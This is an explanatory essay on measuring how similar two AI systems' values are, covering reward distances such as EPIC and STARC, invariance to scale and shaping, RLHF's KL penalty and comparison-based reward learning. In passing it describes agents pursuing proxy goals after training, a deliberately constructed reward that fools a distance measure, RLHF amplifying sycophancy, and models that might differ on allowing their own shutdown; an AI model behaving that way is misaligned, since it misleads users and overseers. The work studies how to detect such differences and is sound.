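# Which differences between two AI systems' values should a similarity measure ignore?

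## What it means for a measure to ignore a difference

A similarity measure for values takes two AI systems and returns a number for how similar their goals are. Developers can use it to check whether a system learned the goal they intended, whether further training changed that goal, or whether two models from different laboratories would make the same decisions. A useful measure must ignore some differences. Two separately trained networks never have identical weights, for example, and a goal scored from 0 to 100 is the same goal when scored from 0 to 1. Whoever builds a measure has to decide which differences to ignore, and a poor choice can hide a difference that the person reading the score needs to know about.

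*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. An agent can reach three states, A, B and C. The user likes A best, then B, then C, but the agent has learned to prefer A, then C, then B. As long as A is available, the agent goes to A, and nobody watching could tell that anything is wrong. It would have passed the usual check at the time, which was to train an agent on the learned goal and watch what it did. If A is unavailable, though, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

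Something similar happens in agents that weren't designed to demonstrate it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to fetch one coloured shape in a maze, some in a single stage and some in two. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and counted which one it reached first. One agent had trained only on a red cross, while another had trained first on a blue object and then on the red cross. Both finished training on the same task, but the second agent kept a strong preference for blue objects. The agents' choices were also consistent. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairings predicted its favourite in about 90% of the rest, excluding near-ties. These are toy agents in 8-by-8 mazes, so we don't know how large the effect would be in a language model.

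### What "values" can refer to

People who compare AI systems' values mean different things by "values". Some mean a function that assigns numbers to outcomes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) separates this function from the value an agent places on its actions, which also depends on what the agent expects to happen next. Two agents can value outcomes identically and still act differently in a game because only one expects its partner to cooperate. A measure computed from their actions would show a difference in values even though the agents differ only in their expectations.

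Others use "values" to mean a pattern of choices. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) traces the philosophical version of this view to Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. On this view, to have desires is just to behave in a way that makes sense in light of those desires. The agent that ranks C above B therefore differs from its user even if A never runs out, because its dispositions differ. *Utility Engineering* (2025) computes a list of utilities from each language model's choices and compares the lists by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as vectors. This assumes that the choices fit a stable list. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) rightly treats that as an open question, since a model that picks A over B, B over C and C over A has no utility function to compare.

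A third group looks inside the network. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, used activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a network's internal signals, to attach a "good" or "bad" pattern to one of two otherwise meaningless zones. They then switched the steering off and let the model choose a zone. The earlier pattern influenced the choice even though the visible text was the same in every condition, so comparing the transcripts up to the choice would have shown no difference.

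Comparing systems' internals can also mislead, because a quantity's label may suggest more than the quantity measures. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a direction in the activations of the language model Qwen3-8B that they call value, meaning the model's estimate of whether its current approach will succeed. Pushing the activations in this direction made the model backtrack less on maths problems, but raising an option's value in the user's prompt did not make the model pick that option more often. Two systems could match perfectly along this direction and still pursue quite different things.

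Each reading needs its own measures: distances between reward functions, distances between behaviours, or scores for how alike two sets of activations are. One kind cannot simply replace another. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that two networks with different outputs must have different activations at some layer (unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference), but networks with the same outputs may still have very different activations.

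### Rewards, policies and regret

Suppose the agent in the A, B, C example moves once from a start state. We can write the user's ranking as 2 points for reaching A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and the agent's learned ranking as 2 for A, 1 for C and 0 for B.

- A *reward function* R(s, a, s′) gives a number to each step an agent takes, from a state s, by an action a, to a next state s′. The user's function gives 2 to the step from the start to A.
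- A *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state; for a language model, of each answer to each prompt. "Go to A nine times in ten, otherwise to B" is a policy.
- The *discounted return* adds up the rewards along a path, G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. Three rewards of 1 with γ = 0.9 come to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.
- The *policy ordering* ranks all possible policies by J(π), the return each earns on average. The user's function puts "always A" (2) above the nine-in-ten policy (1.9), and that above "always B" (1) and "always C" (0).
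- *Regret* is the true reward lost by following a policy chosen with a different reward function. With A available the agent's regret is 0. Without A it is 1 − 0 = 1, which is everything there was to lose.
- A *pseudometric* is a distance d that is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), and gives 0 from anything to itself, but may also give 0 between two different things. "0 if two reward functions have the same favourite state, 1 if not" is a pseudometric here, and it puts the user and the agent at distance 0.

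Regret can be defined in more than one way, and the choice changes the result for this example. Gleave and colleagues prove a bound that compares only the best policy for each reward function. With A available, both best policies go to A, so there is no regret. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) compares any two policies where the learned reward function scores the second at least as high as the first. Moving from "always B" to "always C" is an improvement by the agent's learned reward but loses the user 1 point out of a possible 2, even with A available. This stricter version seems the better default because training often stops short of the best policy, and what the agent does then depends on how the learned reward function ranks mediocre policies.

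### Invariance and the refinement test

A measure is *invariant* to a change in a system if the change leaves the score the same. In the notation of Klabunde and colleagues, a measure m is invariant to a family of transformations if m(x, y) = m(φ(x), φ′(y)) for every φ and φ′ in the family. All the systems that a measure treats as identical form an *equivalence class*. Multiplying the user's rewards by ten gives 20, 10 and 0, which rank every policy as before, so a distance meant to compare policy orderings should put both versions in one class.

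A difference that a measure can safely ignore in one part of a network may matter in another. The order of a network's internal neurons is arbitrary, so most measures of internal similarity ignore it. Klabunde and colleagues note that such a measure, applied to a classifier's outputs, would count a network that is certain of one class as equivalent to a network that is certain of a different class.

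*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) explains how much can be ignored when learning reward functions from data, a related problem. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and let g(R) be what somebody wants to compute from R, such as a best policy. The function f sorts all reward functions into groups that produce the same data, and the paper calls this sorting the *invariance partition* of f. If f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), the data are enough to determine g(R). The partition of f is then said to refine the partition of g, meaning that every group of f lies inside a single group of g.

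The condition carries over to similarity measures with little change. A measure is safe for a use if any two systems that it scores as identical also give the same result in that use. Take the favourite-state distance from the list above. For an agent that will always have A available, and that will reliably take the best option, the distance passes. For an agent that may find A missing it fails, and the user and the agent are the counterexample. (One counterexample is enough to fail a measure, whereas passing one takes an argument about every pair.)

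Whether a measure should ignore a difference between two reward functions depends partly on the environment in which they will be used. Gleave and colleagues built two reward functions for a 3-by-3 grid, Path and Cliff, that have the same best policy as long as every move succeeds. If the agent may slip, the best policy for Cliff changes to a detour along the top row, which incurs a penalty of 1 but avoids the risk of a fall with a penalty of 4. If we compared only the best policies on the non-slippery grid, we would judge the two equivalent. EPIC, the reward distance that Gleave and colleagues propose, ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0.27 for this pair.

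Later computation also can't repair a failure. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from an object inherits the object's invariances. In the opening example, no statistic can recover the order of B and C from records of agents that all went to A.

A measure that fails the test produces *missed differences*, meaning that it gives a score of zero or nearly zero to a difference that matters for the use. A *false alarm* is the opposite error, a large score for a difference that doesn't matter. In the original papers, a "false positive" is a missed difference, not a false alarm, because "positive" means that the two reward functions were measured as alike.

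A measure can pass the refinement test and still raise false alarms. One that gives zero only to exact copies passes for every use, but it is nearly worthless because it separates the user's rewards from the same rewards multiplied by ten. Skalse and colleagues observe in *STARC* that the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of rewards makes both errors. With the user's numbers, (2, 1, 0) and (200, 100, 0) are about 221 apart although they order all policies identically, while (0.02, 0.01, 0) and (−0.02, −0.01, 0) are about 0.045 apart although they order all policies in opposite ways.

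The test doesn't cover that last pair, because it only concerns systems at distance exactly zero. Their score is 0.045, which most people would still read as "practically the same". So it helps to ask both whether a measure ignores a difference and how it comes to ignore it.

### Exact invariance, low sensitivity and lack of coverage

Exact invariance follows from a measure's formula. EPIC cancels both the scale of a reward function and potential shaping, an added term that never changes which policy is best. Gleave and colleagues show two grid rewards, Sparse and Dense, that look very different but have an EPIC distance of exactly 0, because one is a rescaled and shaped version of the other. More data will not change that distance, so anyone who cares about the ignored difference needs another measure. The advantage of an exact invariance is that people can identify it from the definition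 before running an experiment.

When a measure has low sensitivity to a difference, the difference enters the calculation but has almost no weight. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) studied this in BERT, an early language model, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They deleted components of a layer's activations, smallest first, and counted the damage as detected once the measured change exceeded the distance between two copies of the network trained from different random starts. CKA (centred kernel alignment, a common score for how alike two networks' activations are) detected the damage only after 97% of the components were gone. By then, a simple classifier reading sentiment from the layer had dropped from 80% accuracy to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Projection-weighted CCA, a rival measure, detected the damage at about 55%, but its greater sensitivity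 also led to false alarms. It could rate two copies that differed only in their random start as further apart than distant layers of a single network.

Averages over long lists have the same weakness. If two models assign a utility of +1 or −1 to each of a thousand outcomes and disagree on only one, allowing their own shutdown, their cosine similarity is still 0.998. *Utility Engineering* reports that the utilities of larger language models are more alike by this kind of score. That may well be true of most of their preferences, but it is little evidence about any single one. Giving the important items more weight or scoring them separately would fix the low sensitivity. A yardstick like the one Ding and colleagues used at least lets the reader interpret a small number.

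Whatever its formula, a measure can miss a difference through lack of coverage, when the difference appears only in situations that nobody sampled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a well-known older case in which an agent was trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term "non-distinguishing" for levels where pursuing a stand-in goal also achieves the intended one. In its two cheese-finding environments, every training method earned a high return on those levels, including the methods whose agents pursued the stand-in when the two goals required different behavior. Any comparison restricted to non-distinguishing levels would have found these agents similar to the ones that pursued the intended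 goal.

Gleave and colleagues measured the problem by building a case meant to make their own distance, EPIC, fail. Their agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They wrote a reward function, Mirage, that is identical to the true one except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. When they sampled situations from an expert's routes, the EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.00005, the same as between the true reward and itself. Sampling from random movement gave 0.017, and sampling from a mixture of the two gave 0.397. Agents trained on Mirage earned an average return of −30.4, against −5.19 for agents trained on the true reward, so the two low distances were badly wrong.

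The formula was the same in all three cases, and better sampling alone fixed the problem. The mixture worked because the expert often got it around the wall and the random movement then took it away from the goal. But Gleave and colleagues had placed the mirage themselves, so they knew there was a difference to find. Someone comparing two unfamiliar systems doesn't know whether there is one, and could get a score of 0.00005 either because the systems agree or because the sample missed the place where they don't.

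## When the scale and strength of preferences can be ignored

Measures of value similarity ignore scale by design more often than any other difference. EPIC and STARC divide it out of each reward function before comparing, and the cosine similarity in *Utility Engineering* ignores it too. Ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which two models pick the same winner, also ignores how strongly either model prefers that winner. Whether it is safe to ignore these differences depends on how the measure is used. An agent needs only a ranking to choose among guaranteed outcomes, but it also needs the relative strengths of its preferences to choose among risky ones. Even relative strengths aren't enough when its utilities are added to another quantity, because the result then depends on their scale.

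### Order and strength

Suppose two systems face the same three outcomes. The first gives them utilities of 10, 9 and 0, and the second gives them 10, 1 and 0. Both rank the outcomes identically, so they always make the same choice when they can simply pick an outcome. But they choose differently between the middle outcome for certain and a coin toss between the best and the worst. The coin toss has an expected utility of 5 for both, so the first system chooses the middle outcome, which it values at 9, and the second chooses the coin toss, because it values the middle outcome at only 1. This difference matters a great deal if the worst outcome is a disaster, because the second system would gamble whenever the probability of disaster was below 90%, while the first would do so only below 10%.

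Economists call a utility function *ordinal* if only the order of its numbers has meaning, and *cardinal* if the differences between them also have meaning. Choices between gambles are enough to make utility cardinal. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that an agent whose preferences over gambles satisfy four consistency axioms acts as if it maximised the average of some utility function u. Another function v represents the same preferences exactly when v = au + b, where a > 0, so only the unit and zero of u are arbitrary.

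The three outcomes show why. Setting the best outcome's utility to 1 and the worst's to 0 fixes the scale's arbitrary unit and zero. If a system is indifferent between the middle outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise, the middle outcome's utility must be p. That is 0.9 for the first system and 0.1 for the second, whereas the ranking alone would allow any number between 0 and 1.

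Differences in utility also have a behavioural meaning. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, points out that an agent gains more by moving from A to A′ than from B to B′ exactly when it prefers an even gamble on A′ and B to an even gamble on B′ and A. For agents that act over many steps, Skalse and colleagues prove that preferences over gambles on whole paths determine the reward function up to positive scaling and a limited kind of potential shaping, leaving aside steps the agent can never reach. The added constant applies to the total return, because adding 1 to the reward at every step would reward an agent for prolonging any task it can end early.

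*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) has a similar example about learning from comparisons. An agent can stay safe for 0 points, or take a gamble with a 50% chance of a win and a 50% chance of losing 10 points. The win ranks above safety whether it is worth 1 point or 100, but the gamble is only worth taking if the win is worth more than 10. Even error-free comparisons of the three outcomes can't determine whether the agent should gamble.

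Strength of preference can matter even when no chance is involved. If the two systems above must choose between getting the middle outcome twice and getting the best and worst outcomes once each, the first chooses the middle outcomes, which total 18 against 10, and the second chooses the best and worst, which total 10 against 2. So a measure that keeps only the ranking of outcomes passes the refinement test for little more than single choices among known outcomes.

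### Scale against a fixed penalty

Multiplying a whole utility function by ten changes none of these choices, but it matters when an agent weighs its utility against something of fixed size. Suppose two systems have utilities U and 10U, and both receive a penalty of 5 for causing a certain harm. If an act has U = 1 and causes the harm, the first system scores it 1 − 5 = −4 and refuses, while the second scores it 10 − 5 = 5 and goes ahead. The first system accepts the harm whenever U is above 5, and the second whenever U is above 0.5.

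A distance that ignores scale is 0 between the benefits U and 10U. But the complete objectives, benefit minus penalty, aren't multiples of each other, so the same kind of distance between them would be above 0 if the comparison covered harmful acts. Ignoring scale is therefore much safer when the comparison includes every term in each agent's objective.

The usual training of language models on human feedback has a penalty of this kind built in. A reward model scores the answers, and the policy learns to produce answers with high scores while staying close to a reference policy, often the same model before this stage of training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the objective as

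maximise E[ r(x, y) − β KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)) ],

where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward model's score and π_ref the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers, so it grows as the policy drifts, and β sets its weight. The penalty is there because a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

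For a single prompt the best policy takes a few lines to find. We choose the probabilities π(y) to maximise the sum of π(y)[r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))], subject to their adding up to 1. At the maximum, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must be the same for every answer, since otherwise shifting some probability from one answer to another would help. Rearranging gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) derives the same form for answers that a model builds in steps. It replaces r with the value of a step, which includes later rewards and penalties.

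The reward enters only through r/β, so multiplying it by ten has the same effect as dividing the penalty β by ten. Suppose the reference policy gives a flattering answer 10% of the time and a plain one 90% of the time, and the reward model scores the flattering answer 1 point higher. With β = 1, training raises the probability of the flattering answer to 23%. Multiplying all rewards by ten raises it to 99.96%. Adding a constant to every answer's score changes nothing, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to 1.

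Skalse and colleagues prove the general result for a close relative of this objective, in which the agent gets a bonus for entropy, meaning for keeping its actions random. The resulting policy determines the reward function up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its expected reward. Scaling isn't on that list, although it leaves the *optimal* policies unchanged. (Their β is the inverse of the one here, so it multiplies the reward.)

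Scaling up a reward function can reverse the direction in which training shifts the policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case where every sycophantic answer, one that tells users what they want to hear, scores 1. Most other answers score 0, but a small share score much higher. For example, suppose 1% of the other answers score 10 and β is 10. Training then multiplies the odds of a sycophantic answer by e^0.1 / (0.99 + 0.01e), which is about 1.09. If all the rewards are ten times larger, the factor is e / (0.99 + 0.01e^10), or about 0.012. The first reward function slightly raises the odds of sycophancy and the second cuts them by about 99%, although both rank every answer identically and their EPIC distance is 0.

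A measure can safely ignore the scale of the raw scores if developers divide all rewards by their standard deviation σ before training, because r and 10r then become the same. But the division also turns the effective penalty weight into σβ, so the spread of the scores affects how far the policy moves. The balance between reward and penalty seems to matter in practice too. In *GuirlVG* (2025), which trained a model to locate items on computer screens, a penalty that grew with the reward gave results 1.8% better than the best fixed β. That is one experiment on one task, so the algebra is the better reason to check how training will treat scale when comparing two reward models.

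### What noisy comparisons reveal

Most reward models learn from comparisons, in which a judge sees two answers and picks the better one. It isn't obvious that such data contain any information about strength. Skalse and colleagues show that it depends on the judge's mistakes. Judges who never err reveal only the order of the things they compare, however many comparisons they make. The alternative is a judge who errs more often when the two are close, according to the formula

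P(judge prefers 2 to 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G₂ − G₁))),

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two paths, and a larger β means a more reliable judge. With β = 1, a judge who shares the first system's utilities of 10, 9 and 0 picks the best outcome over the middle one 73% of the time. A judge with 10, 1 and 0 does so 99.99% of the time. The error rate measures the gap. Given unlimited comparisons of this kind between all possible stretches of path, the reward of every possible step follows exactly, including its scale. An imperfect judge is more informative than a perfect one.

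This result depends heavily on its assumptions, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. The formula contains only the product of β and the difference in return, so a judge with doubled rewards and half the reliability would produce the same data, and the scale is known only if β is known. The result also depends on how the judge's errors are distributed. If a judge errs in 10% of comparisons regardless of the gap, the choices again show only the order. If the errors follow a bell curve instead of the formula above, the first judge's choice rates imply that the gap between middle and worst is about six times the gap between best and middle, rather than the nine times implied by the formula.

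There is also too little data to measure the strongest preferences. At a gap of 9 the judge errs about once in 8,100 comparisons, and at a gap of 12 about once in 163,000. No realistic set of labels could distinguish these error rates, so the size of a very large learned gap mostly reflects how the reward model extrapolates. *ResponseRank* (2025) argues, however, that in ordinary training the smoothness of neural networks and the assumption of a single consistent utility function help reward models learn meaningful differences. That seems plausible for moderate gaps between similar answers.

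Xing (2026) argues in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that people may split evenly between two answers because the answers are about equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that is hard to notice. Standard training treats both cases as a small difference in reward. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice are the true difference in reward multiplied by the judge's attention to that pair, plus a default tendency. Constant attention only rescales the reward, but if attention varies between pairs, the fitted reward can rank answers in the wrong order even when most judges get every pair right.

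For example, let the log-odds be 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C and 0.5 for B over C. No single set of scores fits, because the figures for A over B and B over C add up to 0.6 for A over C, not 0.1. The closest fit puts B above A, even though A is preferred to B, because B beats C so clearly. Xing found more inconsistencies of this kind than chance would produce in human votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing language models. These could have other explanations, such as voters caring about different things. Whatever the explanation, two reward models trained on the same underlying values can differ in strength of preference because their judges paid attention to different things, and a measure that counts strength would mistake this for a difference in values.

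### Adding and comparing utilities across systems

A developer may also want to combine the preferences of several systems, for instance by adding two reward models' scores or, as a precaution, using the lower one. Economists studied the same problem for the welfare of different people. Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, observed that requiring a judgement to stay the same under some change makes a type of information "inadmissible". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out the resulting conditions. Under each condition, certain changes to a group of utility functions leave its information intact, and a rule for combining the functions must give the same answer before and after any such change. In the table, uᵢ is the utility function of system i.

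| Use of the utilities | Harmless changes | Information the use needs |
|---|---|---|
| Each system picks alone, without risk | Any order-preserving change, different for each system | Order within each system |
| Each system picks alone between gambles | aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, different for each system | Relative strength within each system |
| Pick the option whose lowest utility is highest (maximin) | One order-preserving change, the same for all systems | Levels comparable across systems |
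| Pick the option with the highest total | auᵢ + bᵢ, with the same a for all systems | Units comparable across systems |

Suppose one system gives option x a utility of 1 and option y a utility of 0, while another gives them 1 and 3. The totals are 2 for x and 3 for y, so choosing the higher total selects y. Multiplying the first system's utilities by ten changes the totals to 11 and 3, which selects x, although neither system would act differently by itself. Adding 5 to the first system's original utilities makes the totals 7 and 8, which still selects y. But it changes the choice from x to y under maximin, which selects the option whose lowest utility is highest. A measure that ignores scale and constants would treat all three versions of the first system as the same, and a developer who swapped one for another could get a different decision.

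Knowing the strength of preferences within each system doesn't make up for the lack of a common unit between systems. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, if utilities are ordinal and not comparable between individuals, a rule for combining rankings must let one individual dictate the result if it works for any set of individual rankings of three or more options, respects unanimity, and ranks each pair of options using only the preferences about that pair. Sen proved in 1970 that this still holds for cardinal utilities, which measure strength of preference, as long as they remain non-comparable.

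Many economists have held that no common unit exists for comparing the strength of different people's preferences. Narens and Luce (1983) quote the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible to feeling than another, and that nobody could discover this if the ratio were the same for everything. Lionel Robbins and Arrow took similar positions in the twentieth century. The argument applies at least as well to artificial systems, since multiplying all of a system's utilities by a thousand does not change its choices between gambles.

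Harsanyi replies that such comparisons are fallible but meaningful. On his account, the same psychological laws determine everyone's utility from their circumstances and personal characteristics, so we can estimate how another person would feel and be right or wrong about it. The argument is reasonable for people but weaker for two AI systems with different designs and training, because nobody knows of any comparable laws for them.

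In *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, List (2002) argues that we can compare different people's utilities, even though observation alone can't settle the comparison. We can settle it by assuming a fixed connection between utility and something observable, or by deciding that certain states should count equally for everyone. List compares this to translation, where long-standing conventions pick one translation scheme from several that fit speakers' behavior.

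A third approach constructs a common unit from each system's own preferences. *Relative utilitarianism* rescales every individual's utilities so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, then adds them. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, explains that this needs no assumption of comparability because ratios of utility differences stay the same whatever unit and zero each individual uses. However, options nobody would choose can affect the result. Suppose one system rates x, y and z at 10, 6 and 0, and another rates them at 5, 10 and 0. After rescaling, y beats x by 1.6 to 1.5. Now add a fourth option, which the first system rates at 0 and the second at −40. The second system's rescaled utility for x rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and x beats y by 1.9 to 1.6. Any measure that sets its unit from the range of options it includes has this weakness.

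For reward models, the training procedure can provide a better unit. If a developer trains with two reward models using the same KL penalty β, a score difference of β multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by e in both cases. This is a fixed connection of the kind List describes, so we can meaningfully say that one reward model has ten times as much effect on the log-odds as the other. That is no reason to give its preferences ten times the weight.

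## Reward distances that ignore shaping and scale

Besides scale, the EPIC distance ignores potential shaping, which designers often add to guide an agent towards a distant goal. For example, a robot that earns a point only when it reaches a door may wander for a long time before it earns anything, so its designers may also reward it for getting closer. A distance that counted these extra rewards would wrongly show a difference in values whenever only one of two designers had added them.

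### Potential shaping

Careless hints can change the goal. If the robot earns a point for every step towards the door and loses nothing for stepping back, it can earn points forever by walking back and forth. Potential shaping prevents this by charging the agent for going back. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

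If two states have Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 10, and γ = 0.9, then moving from x to y adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and moving back adds 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. The move back comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 × −10 = −9, and the round trip adds 9 − 9 = 0.

Something similar happens on every path. Over T steps the added terms come to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. As T grows, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to nothing and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't influence where it starts, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves the policy ordering intact. (If episodes end after a limited number of steps, the last potential stays in the sum, and the designer has to give every possible ending the same potential.)

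In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential shaping preserves the best policies under all dynamics, that is, for any probabilities of actions leading to new states. They also proved that, unless we know more about the environment, any change other than positive scaling and potential shaping can make the agent prefer a worse policy. So a distance that must work in unknown environments can ignore only these two changes.

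The theorem matters for newer systems in which a language model supplies the hints. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), a language model gives scores between 0 and 1 that serve as potentials, so a bad score may slow learning but can't change which policy is best. In Eureka and Text2Reward, a language model writes the whole reward function as code. These systems have no such guarantee, because the code can add terms of any form.

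Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps explain why potentials are harmless. A learner that receives the shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that doesn't receive them but starts with the potentials built into its estimates of what each action is worth.

Shaping can still affect how well an agent performs when training is short. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) trained agents to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. Agents trained on the true reward earned 9.61 per episode, while agents trained on a shaped version earned 12.0, although both reward functions have the same best policies. EPIC assigns the two a distance of 0, which is right for comparing what agents are ultimately after but wrong for choosing a reward function for a fixed training budget.

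The cancellation also depends on the discount rate. Suppose the true reward is 1 for entering x, and a designer who assumes γ = 0.9 shapes it with the potentials above. An agent that starts at x and discounts by 0.9 will stay there. An agent that discounts by 0.5 will go to y and stay there. The shaped reward gives it 9 for the move and −1 for each later step, a discounted total of 8, whereas staying at x gives a total of 2. A distance computed with γ = 0.9 would miss this difference. For reward functions inferred from behaviour, the right γ may be unknown. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, had to choose it by trying several values.

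### How EPIC compares two reward functions

EPIC stands for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Gleave and colleagues first canonicalise each reward function, which removes the shaping, and then correlate the results, which removes the scale. The canonicalised reward is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The capital letters are random draws. A is an action, and S and S′ are states drawn independently from the same distribution. So E[R(s, A, S′)] is the average reward for leaving s, E[R(s′, A, S′)] is the average reward for leaving s′, and E[R(S, A, S′)] is the average reward over all three draws.

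If Φ(s) rises by 1, the reward for the step falls by 1. The average reward for leaving s also falls by 1, and the formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. If Φ(s′) rises by 1, the reward for the step rises by γ, but γ times the average reward for leaving s′ falls by γ, so these changes cancel too. The potentials of the randomly drawn states also enter these averages, but they cancel among themselves because S and S′ have the same distribution. The last term removes any constant added to every reward.

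In this example, an agent can choose its next state, x or y, at every step. The true reward R is 1 for entering y, and R′ adds the shaping from above, with γ = 0.9, Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 10.

| Step | R | R′ | C(R) | C(R′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x to x | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| x to y | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| y to x | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| y to y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that goes from x to y and stays there earns a discounted total of 10 under both reward functions. Under R it earns 1 at every step, while under R′ it earns 10 at once and nothing afterwards. For R′, the average reward is 5 for leaving x, −5 for leaving y and 0 overall, so the canonicalised reward for the step from x to y is 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5. Calculating the other entries in the same way gives identical canonicalised columns for R and R′.

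EPIC then takes the *Pearson distance* between the two canonicalised columns,

D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is their correlation over steps drawn from the coverage distribution. Correlation ignores positive scaling and added constants. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. The raw columns R and R′ have a correlation of 0.71 and hence a distance of 0.38. After canonicalisation the distance is 0.

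Gleave and colleagues tried a baseline that correlates the total returns of whole episodes. Shaping affects a return only through the episode's first and last states, and the baseline removes this effect if every episode starts in the same place. If the starting state varies, shaping can change the distance to anything between 0 and 1. In a task where the agent moves along a line, the baseline gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent reward functions, while EPIC gave less than 0.001. A rough version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in that task in 17 seconds, whereas training policies on the reward functions took over four hours.

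The definition also explains the distance of 0.27 between Path and Cliff, the two grid rewards that have the same best policy unless the agent can slip. That distance corresponds to a correlation of 0.85. Gleave and colleagues sampled all states and actions equally, so a step off the cliff counted as much as any other step, even though the best policy on the non-slippery grid never takes it. Since the two rewards aren't scaled or shaped versions of each other, the converse in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* implies that their best policies differ in some environment, and the slippery grid is one example.

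### Distances and returns in a maze

Gleave and colleagues tested whether EPIC predicts how well training will go in PointMaze, the walled maze for which they also wrote Mirage. They learned reward functions in four ways: by regression on the true rewards, from comparisons between short paths, and by two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. For each learned reward, they measured its EPIC distance from the true reward, trained new policies on the learned reward, and recorded how much true reward those policies earned. They also trained policies in a test maze with the wall in a different position, where the old policies would run into it.

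| Reward function | Distance × 1000, random coverage | Expert coverage | Mixture | Return, training maze | Return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
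| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Except for Mirage, the distances clearly separate the good reward functions from the bad ones, whichever coverage distribution we use. This holds for the test maze too, although all the samples came from the training maze. Finer distinctions are less reliable. The reward learned from comparisons is about twice as far from the true reward as the regression reward is, but it led to a better return in the test maze. The table covers only four learned rewards, two good and two bad, so it is evidence that EPIC can detect large failures, but of little else.

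The AIRL results are the best argument for comparing reward functions directly. AIRL trains a policy alongside each reward function, and these policies did well in the training maze, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05, so anyone judging the rewards by these policies would have approved them. But new policies trained from scratch on the same rewards earned about −27 and −31, because they visited other parts of the maze, where the rewards are badly wrong.

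Under random coverage, Mirage looks better than all four learned rewards, with a distance of 17.0 against 35.8 for the best of them, although it is about as bad as the worst. The wide 95% interval for Mirage's distance, from 3.5 to 35.2, was a warning sign. Random movement seldom reaches the spot with the false high reward, so the result depends heavily on a few chance visits, and repeating the calculation with fresh samples would have shown that it was unstable. Under expert coverage there was no such warning, because the interval was narrow, from 0.02 to 0.09, even though every value in it was far too low.

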